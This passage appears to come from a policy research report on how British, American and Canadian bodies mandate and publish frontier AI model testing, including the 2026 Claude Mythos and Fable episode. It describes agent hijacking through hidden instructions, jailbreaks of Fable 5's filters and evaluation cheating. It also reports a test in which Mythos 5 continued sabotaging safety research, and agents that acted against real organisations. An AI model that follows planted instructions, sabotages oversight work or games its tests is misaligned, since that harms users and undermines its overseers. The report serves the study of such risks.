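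An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump called off a planned signing and told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead, according to Breaking Defense. The cut to 30 days probably does the least harm to tests that agencies can run from a prepared set of tasks, such as cyber benchmarks. It would do more harm to searches for rare misbehaviour over long runs.

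Clause (c) disclaims compulsory licensing, though how voluntary the scheme was in practice depends on what happened in 2026. The general provisions at the end of the order preserve agencies' existing legal authority, including NIST's. The US Center can therefore continue testing for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but it has no say in which models get the label.

Concern about a narrow set of risks may well have led the government to choose a security agency for the testing, even though it looks as if the agency narrowed the list. Breaking Defense traces the order to alarm about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

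The NSA's testing task also changed little between Biden and Trump. Biden told the agency to test for cyber misuse, and Trump in effect did the same. Biden also named it among several agencies that should prioritise AI safety research, but he didn't ask it to test for misalignment. Over the same period, NIST's list of what to test changed a good deal. This fits the idea that an intelligence agency is given the same kind of assignment whoever is in office, while a measurement body tests what its current superiors care about. But the comparison covers only two presidents, and both may have chosen the task because they knew what the NSA is good at.

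### Control for the security agencies, alignment for the companies

Three days after the order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a change from putting governance first to putting fast adoption first. The new memorandum's addressees include the defense, energy and homeland security secretaries and the intelligence chiefs, but not the commerce secretary. Nothing in it replaces how Biden's memorandum divided pre-release testing.

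NSPM-11 covers AI that the security agencies use themselves, but it contains some of the most direct language on misalignment and loss of control in any current American text. It requires agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, so a system that fails on this is close to being misaligned. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and failing on that is close to a loss of control.

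The same paragraph requires agencies to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or altering a system that the armed forces depend on, so the concern about control is partly about suppliers, not only about AI that misbehaves. Still, Trump gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Those methods are unlikely to ignore two of the four properties that the agencies have to assure. An intelligence agency could therefore end up with good tests of whether people can control a model, but use them only on its own tools.

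That complicates the expectation that security agencies care about misuse and little else. Armies have long wanted weapons that do what their commanders order. When an agency uses a model itself, the model's disobedience can interfere with the agency's main mission. Disobedient models on the open market are for others to deal with, unless they break into a system.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, covers the alignment of commercial models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal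 team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members oversees all three layers.

The accord's wording on unintended hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments. These incidents seem to have brought misalignment into an American text within months, after a year in which the US Center's published instructions hadn't mentioned it. But the accord assigns the checking to companies and the auditors they hire, and gives government testers no task. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. Its signatories also differ from the five developers that have access agreements with the US Center. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't among the five, while Microsoft is one of the five and didn't sign.

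On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon. The vice president and the defense and treasury secretaries also have seats. None of the members named in these reports comes from the Commerce Department.

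The task force's published charter language gives it no testing duty. It must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation, and it must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), what the federal government is responsible for. That last item could reopen the question of how testing is divided. Clayton's public remarks give some idea of the starting point. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected calls from AI company leaders for a coordinated slowdown.

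### Canada's two research streams

The Canadian Institute's mandate reads like that of a research funder. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, describes the Institute's role as improving scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced systems and producing tools for dealing with those risks. The priorities for 2025–26 were assessing risk, studying how AI systems work and interact with the world, and finding ways to make them safer.

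The Institute pursues these through two streams. Academics propose and lead the projects in the first, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research manages. Those projects include work on misinformation, models aligned with human values, synthetic content in the justice system and bias against speakers of minority dialects. The government directs the second stream through the National Research Council. It covers deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for evaluating models. The Institute also signed a $1 million partnership with the UK Institute in July 2025 to fund alignment research.

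Bias therefore remained a subject of Canada's work, though the UK had taken it off its testers' list and the US had left it out of its own. The briefing mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons only as background, in a sentence about the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park. This is roughly what one would expect from an innovation department that wants people to trust AI, since people are more likely to encounter a deepfake or a biased system than a nerve agent. But Canada also has strong university laboratories and no confirmed access to unreleased models. Academics can study dialect bias without security clearances or a developer's permission, so another department might have produced the same list.

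Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, contributes to cyber defence through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Communications Security Establishment Act permits the agency to test and evaluate products, software and systems, including for vulnerabilities. That wording seems broad enough to cover an AI model, but it only gives permission, which is much weaker than the duty Trump gave the NSA to help build a benchmark. The briefing on the Canadian Institute doesn't mention the cyber centre.

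### The lists side by side

In the table, "no" means only that the text doesn't name the risk as something to test, check or study. The row for Biden's memorandum covers its provisions on testing, and the row for the accord is based on Mascellino's description.

| Text | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Nuclear | Crime | Bias and social harm | Foreign models | Misalignment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
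| UK founding paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Cybercrime | Yes | Not singled out | "Tendencies", in passing | Yes |
| UK renaming texts, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Excluded | Models of any origin | Hinted at | Hinted at |
| US memorandum, 2024 (rescinded) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Where appropriate | No | No | As autonomy |
| US Commerce statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
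| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| NSPM-11, 2026 (agencies' own systems) | Security of AI systems | No | No | No | Ideological bias | Intelligence analysis | As steerability | As controllability |
| White House accord, 2026 (companies check) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unintended hacking |
| Canadian briefing, 2025 | Background only | Background only | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Autonomous agents |

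Only Biden's memorandum includes nuclear risk, which he assigned to the department that already had the weapons expertise. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and neither a science ministry nor a standards institute holds it. That probably explains the risk's absence from the other documents better than a lack of concern does. A testing body's institutional home can therefore keep a risk off its list because the people who could test for it work elsewhere.

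The table also shows why counting risks is a poor way to compare governments. The order has one "yes" in its row, but it added to the US Center's existing programme, which also covers biology and chemistry. Together, the American texts still in force cover more risks than the order does, but none of them gives a government body the job of testing American commercial models for misalignment.

### From instruction to test

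Very little in these texts requires anyone to test a particular model for a particular risk. Biden's memorandum came closest by calling for tests of two models within 180 days, but this depended on the companies' cooperation. The British founding paper lists what early tests would "likely" cover. Trump's order requires three agencies to build a benchmark but does not require any developer to submit a model for access.

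The texts are better evidence of priorities and authority. Only the NSA's director can designate a covered frontier model, however much NIST knows about it. A tester at the UK Institute who wants computing time for alignment work can quote Kyle's statement to Parliament. A tester at the US Center would have to argue that misalignment is a demonstrable risk to national security. That argument may be fairly easy to win after the summer's incidents, but the UK tester doesn't need to make it.

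What testers work on can differ from what their mandates say. The US Center, for example, has published research on cheating in evaluations, which Lutnick's statement never mentions. A topic can also stay in a founding paper for years without anyone running a test on it. And a mandate sometimes describes existing work rather than directing it, which Kyle and Hogarth maintained was the case with the British renaming. If they were right, the 2025 texts describe what the staff were already doing, and the new name changed less than its critics feared.

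Some of the American instructions are also secret. The cyber benchmark is classified, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The framework presumably sets out what the agencies may do with a model during the 30 days. If it allows tests for deception or loss of control, the public texts understate what the American government has asked its testers to look for.

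## What the three bodies have tested, and with what staff and money

A testing body's publications are usually better evidence of its priorities than its mandate, which can go unused for years. The UK Institute (AISI) lists 97 posts and reports on its website, dated from February 2024 to late October 2026. The US Center has published about 15 studies and guidance documents on particular risks since 2024. The Canadian Institute has mostly funded research by others.

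### Counting the published work

The table counts evaluations, research and guidance that deal with an identifiable risk. Each item appears in only one row, based on its title and summary. The table leaves out partnerships, grants, events, progress reports, statistical methods and general-purpose tools, which make up 46 of the 97 British entries. The British columns split at the renaming on 14 February 2025 and at the end of July 2026, the month the government announced the move to the Cabinet Office. The American columns are divided by the Center's three names.

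| Subject | UK, Feb 2024 to renaming | UK, renaming to July 2026 | UK, Aug to Oct 2026 | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 to June 2025 | US, as CAISI | US, as CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (cyber, biological, chemical, crime) | 1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Safeguards and the security of models | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Influence on people and society | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
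| Several subjects at once | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | 8 | 38 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Of these, on Chinese models | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The misalignment row includes three posts about cheating in evaluations (one British, two American), because an agent that games its test is using means nobody intended. A measurement scientist might call this a badly built test, and on that view the US Center published nothing on misalignment in its year or so as CAISI. The misuse row includes two British posts on using AI for cyber defence, although they are about helping defenders. The table omits the British entry on funding 60 alignment projects because it concerns a grant, and the American draft on uplift studies because it concerns a method.

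The American figures could be off by one or two, because NIST's list of the Center's news is incomplete. For example, it omits a report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which the table includes. The count also treats a short blog post the same as a study that took a year.

### What Britain published after the renaming

Judging by the list, work on AI escaping human control grew after the renaming, though critics had feared a retreat from safety to national security. Such work accounts for 14 of the 38 items between the renaming and the transfer, more than any other subject. Two of the 14, one on how to evaluate control measures and one on whether models can copy themselves, came out within three months of the renaming, so the staff had almost certainly started them before it.

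The renaming did not end bias research either, because the team had done hardly any. None of the 25 entries from before the renaming has bias as its subject, even though the founding paper had promised early tests for it. Kyle's statement that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on therefore seems to describe the team's work more accurately than its mandate. Research on AI's social effects continued, with studies of how chatbots persuade people, what answers they give voters and how readily they flatter their users.

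Judging by the list, the new name had no quick effect on cyber testing either. All nine items on hacking or cyber defence from the middle period appeared after 19 February 2026, a year after the renaming. But the Institute was probably testing hacking skill well before that. In July 2026 it compared its latest results with "internal evaluations" that it had not published at the time, which covered openly available models released between January and September 2025.

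Ministers' instructions seem to have produced the work on crime. The criminal misuse team that Kyle announced in Munich had published a post on future crimes by early July 2025, and a framework for testing AI's help with fraud followed in early 2026. That is fairly slow for a team with a minister's backing, but about what one would expect if it had to hire people first.

A less expected change appears in the posts that AISI labels "Red Team", the usual name for people who probe a system as an attacker would. All six posts up to October 2025 were about safeguards or the security of models. Six of the seven since then are about how models behave or how to monitor them, including whether a model would sabotage safety research. This change happened mostly inside the science department, under one name, and fits poorly with Wilson's and Biber's accounts, in which a profession keeps doing what it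 was trained to do. Breaking a safeguard and provoking an agent into misbehaving may simply need similar skills.

The Institute now lists seven research areas. Three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) concern what AI might do by itself, and two concern what people might do with it. The Institute published a research agenda in May 2025 and its first Frontier AI Trends Report that December. The Trends Report pooled two years of evaluations to describe how AI was developing, so it drew on far more testing than the individual posts show.

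Three of the five items since the transfer are about misalignment, specifically agents that took actions nobody had sanctioned. The first disclosed that agents in one of the Institute's own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, and the other two followed up with simulations and an investigation. The list doesn't date the disclosure, which could be from late July. The accident in that test explains this cluster much better than the new parent department does. The remaining two items, on biological AI models, are the first on the list devoted to biology.

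### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center's first published tests were done jointly with the British before the models were released. They covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Since the Center was renamed in June 2025, all its published evaluations of individual models have been of Chinese models.

The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025 and compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8%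 for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, was narrower. Testers measured the Moonshot AI model's skill at hacking, programming, science and mathematics, then asked it political questions in four languages. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. On one mathematics competition it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. The Center also tracked the model's downloads, which indicate market share rather than danger.

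By May 2026 the Center was summarising a model's abilities in a single number. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) borrows a method from school examinations. Each model has a skill level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The Center works out the skill levels that best fit the results and puts them on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed more than nine times in ten. The Center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested about two.

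Cyber skill makes up only a fifth of that number. The rest comes from software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the eight-month figure is a better measure of who is ahead than of what a criminal could do. The published evaluation covers ability and cost but includes no results on safeguards.

CAISI returned to security in two reports in July 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model helped with cyberattacks when asked and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the British, covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared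 with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers noted that the network had no active defenders and a deliberate way in. A sixth item, on GLM-5.3, followed that model's release in August.

The subject of these reports came from the president. NIST wrote in the first one that it was responding to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the Center to evaluate leading Chinese models. But the staff's methods reflect the standards institute's habits. For DeepSeek V4, they chose all the benchmarks before seeing any results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check their set-up, and published margins of error. They also found that the model was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Seven months earlier the Center had found the opposite about DeepSeek's prices, and Lutnick had emphasized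 the comparison between American and Chinese AI, so an office writing only to please him would probably have left the new figure out.

Lutnick had also asked for a search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign models. The main findings of the first five reports don't mention such a search. It is difficult to do, and a serious discovery might well be classified.

### Agents, hijackers and incidents

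The Center's other main interest is agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. In the 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents based on American models. The hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

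Work on hijacking began before the renaming and continued after it. In its account of the early experiments, NIST concluded that evaluations have to adapt, because a model that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, citing public safety and AI adoption as reasons. Since a hijacked agent does what an attacker wants, this is mainly research on misuse. Hijacking research suits a standards institute well, because a tester can count how many hidden instructions the agent obeyed.

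In October 2026 the Center went further with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is guidance rather than a test of any model. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. Such behavior is close to what the field usually means by loss of control. The NSA helped write the document, which is some evidence against the idea that an intelligence agency will consider only misuse, although the advice follows the usual stages of a cybersecurity plan: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

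### Canada's grants and joint tests

The Canadian Institute has never changed its name or department, so its work can't be compared before and after such a change. The briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists ten small research grants announced in June 2025, two longer collaborative projects that started that November, and 13 projects directed by the government.

The Canadian body has done its testing jointly with other countries. It contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and the UK, and it published joint test results at the Paris summit in February 2025. Canada and Australia lead the international network's research on synthetic content such as deepfakes. The Canadian body also has an agreement with the Toronto developer Cohere.

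The Canadian AI Safety Institute names systems that "hinder human oversight" among the risks it is meant to address. Its first blog post, in July 2026, was about what information evaluators should share with their results. By then the British list had more than 80 entries.

### Money and people

The UK AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. As its staff grew, it also published more on particular risks, going from fewer than one item a month before it was renamed to about two a month afterwards. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

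The US Center gets $10 million a year, which is about one-eighth of the British figure, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November 2026. The Canadian Institute started with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, so its average annual budget is slightly smaller than the American one. The US Center may get more money. Budget slides from NIST (2026) include an extra $17 million for AI in the 2027 request, but Congress hadn't settled the budget as of June, and the slides don't show how much would go to the Center.

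Staff losses have probably hurt the Americans at least as much as the small budget. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and called the AI Safety Institute "gutted". Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and the institute was about a year old. NIST had lost roughly 420 people by that May (NIST, 2025). A senior NIST official told CyberScoop that the figure was more than 700 by early 2026. These figures cover all of NIST, and nobody seems to have published a reliable headcount for the Center.

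The Center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns for the job and removed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account, reports that the Washington Post's sources blamed his earlier job at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to MeriTalk.

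The UK Institute has changed leaders too. Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, was running it in December 2025, and two other directors signed the letter to the prime minister in November 2026. But its research continued at much the same pace, perhaps because a body with 100 technical staff depends less on any one person.

### The move towards the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House (summarised in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In April, the month the Center changed directors, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage it.

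A White House official defended the plan by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the Center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI policy. The argument has some merit, because a tester whose warning has to pass through a standards institute and a large department may deliver it after the model has been released. Supporters quoted by ABC News add that closeness to the president could bring the Center more attention, and perhaps more money.

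The objection is that the White House also wants American AI companies to win. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or bury findings the industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving the testing to nonpartisan technical experts. Some in the industry also liked the Center where it was. In May, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance called it "the right institutional home" for evaluating AI, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Companies may well prefer a tester that works through voluntary standards and has no power over them.

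According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said in July 2025 that NIST should turn from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements, and return to standardising evaluations later. If he still thinks so, moving the staff closer to him could reduce testing. The summer's incidents may have changed his mind, since he had been helping to manage the Center for about six months when the October guidance came out.

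### What best explains the changes in topic

The biggest change in the American record came after June 2025, when Chinese models went from being the subject of no published reports to being the subject of six out of nine items. Neither a new home nor the budget can be the cause, since the Center stayed in NIST and Araujo and colleagues had already reported $10 million for 2024/25. The timing fits a response to political orders. Lutnick's instruction came in June, the Action Plan soon after, and the first report at the end of September. In March 2026 the Center's chief of staff presented five areas of focus. The slides (NIST, 2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy first and included competition with China.

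Staff losses are harder to rule out as an explanation because they came only months before the new orders. A short-staffed team would naturally choose models that anyone can download and tests that already exist, and for DeepSeek V4 the team ran the agents with the UK Institute's Inspect software. But a staff shortage doesn't explain why the team picked Chinese models over free American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which appeared in the DeepSeek report only for comparison.

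New directors made little visible difference. The 2026 reports resemble the one from September 2025, although the Center's leadership was changing and, from April, two White House officials were helping to manage it. Orders from a cabinet secretary and the president seem to have mattered more than who was director. If the planned move to the White House matters, it might be because those orders would reach the Center more directly.

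Money is the most likely reason for Britain's range of topics. An institute with £66 million can study persuasion, fraud and self-copying at the same time without taking people away from cyber tests. That makes the British record a poor test of Biber's theory, which is about agencies that have to choose. The record does suggest that a generous budget can protect hard-to-measure work even when ministers are talking mainly about crime and security. The counts can't show whether the same money would have produced the same range inside GCHQ.

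### The tests missing from the counts

NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only five of them, or at most one in eight, were public: the two joint tests with Britain and the evaluations of DeepSeek's first models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4. If ten of the unpublished evaluations had tested how models behave on their own, the American record would look much more like the British one.

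Whether a test is published depends partly on how the Center gets the model. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, test it without the developer's permission and publish the result, but an unreleased American model comes with a confidentiality agreement. The Center may therefore spend most of its time on American models and still appear to focus only on Chinese ones. The halt in publication that the Associated Press reported in November further limits the public record.

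Secrecy also hides some risks more than others. Testers can publish a method for monitoring a disobedient AI agent without helping anybody do harm, but a list of the steps at which a model helped with a nerve agent could help someone make one. In its May 2024 snapshot, the UK Institute said it was testing models' chemical and biological abilities, yet its list has no study devoted to biology until October 2026. Misalignment accounts for a large share of the British total, probably in part because it is safer to write about.

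The NSA is the extreme case. It has the most formal power over American model testing, but its benchmark is classified, so it would score zero in a count of public test results.

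## How governments handled the same models in 2026

Because so many tests are unpublished, following a single model through several governments is useful. If two agencies had the same model and treated it differently, the model can't be the reason. The best example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. British and American agencies both had access to them in the spring and summer of 2026, and in June the US government forced two of the models off the market for almost three weeks.

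### Mythos Preview in April and May

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability. About 40 organisations got access, according to Security Boulevard (2026), and Anthropic named only 12 of them.

The NSA was reportedly one of the others. Axios reported on 19 April that the agency was using the model, even though its parent, the defense department, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. Two days later Axios reported that CISA, which helps to protect banks and power plants, had no access. In this case, an agency's parent department was a poor predictor of its access.

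Tom's Hardware later relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive cyber operations, with half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. People who use a model this way probably learn a lot about its abilities, but such use isn't testing in the usual sense, because nobody can compare the results with those for the previous model.

The UK's AI Security Institute did run comparable tests. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the Institute had early access, and MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) says it published results on 13 April. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The Institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network,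 which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts.

A month later the Institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In February the Institute had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

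As in the later test of Kimi K3, there were no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. They ended by recommending ordinary precautions, such as installing security updates.

The Institute may also have given British intelligence access to Mythos. Security Boulevard reported that the NSA's British counterparts "are said to" use the model through the Institute. If that's right, British intelligence got access through a civilian institute in a science ministry, whereas the NSA had its own. The Institute's civilian status then wouldn't have kept intelligence agencies from using the model, though this rests on one second-hand sentence.

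The British tests probably went beyond hacking. In its April *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic thanked unnamed testers, "including government organizations", whose work covered cyber risks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The card also includes an outside test of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic didn't name the tester, but two months later it credited the UK Institute with a test of the same design.

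### What the June system card credits to governments

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners. The *System Card* (2026) for both includes the UK Institute's own summaries of its tests, which cover all three kinds of testing: capability, safeguards and behaviour.

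Mythos 5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, but no model completed an attack on a new network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

Within a few hours, the British testers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. They were still working on this when the model was released. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts against similar filters on an older model produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. The competitors had less access than the Institute did, and the Institute warned against treating the time its testers took as a measure of how strong the filters were.

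In the behaviour test, testers gave Mythos 5 a record of work in which it had apparently already begun to undermine a safety research project. It continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two other Claude models. Without that record, it never sabotaged anything. The testers thought the result noteworthy but were unsure what it implied for real use.

Four headings in the card's table of contents name the UK Institute, and none names another government body. One outside partner that tested the filters is anonymous and could be a company or an agency. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government had also helped to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, along with the UK Institute and private testers. The company didn't say which US agency had taken part or what it had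 found.

| Body | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Findings it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Institute | Early access | Tested cyber skill, safeguards and behaviour | Cyber results in April and May; summaries in the June system card |
| US Center | Unconfirmed | Tested Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic | None known |
| NSA | In use, according to press reports | Unconfirmed | None known |
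| CISA | None as of 21 April | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Canadian Institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None known |

As with the counts of published work, "none known" may reflect secrecy rather than a lack of testing.

### From the executive order to the export controls

Anthropic released the two models a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, before agencies had set up the order's voluntary scheme for early access.

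At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Lutnick had used export controls to require a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone late that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

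Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, but said it had received only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, reports that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, had worded requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

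Anthropic played down the finding. Its staff tried the exploit task on eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. The company distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets one kind of answer out of a model, from a universal one, which opens up a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It considered Amazon's a mild example of the narrow kind. It added that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act, and proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover.

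Amazon's method would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic called the potential jailbreaks it had been told about either benign or minor, yet its own system card, published three days earlier, included the British finding that a jailbreak sometimes let Fable 5 take several steps of a malicious task. Both can be true if weaker models could have done the same things, but the British summary doesn't address whether they could.

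Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official defence of the decision. At a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), a congresswoman asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the US Center, elsewhere in the department. He cited no test results in the exchanges S&P Global reported.

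Kessler also acknowledged that the action had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they don't have to sign off on the "is-informed" letter that Lutnick used, which is a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Using the letter removed a step at which specialists from outside Commerce might have asked for the evidence.

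The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching someone who shouldn't have them. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

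Testers may have influenced the return more than the withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to the company, researchers from the US Center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US Center's own verdict isn't public. If Anthropic reported it accurately, the government's main civilian testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness had led to the ban.

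### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' single unnamed source said the request, from the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser, cited security concerns. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch.

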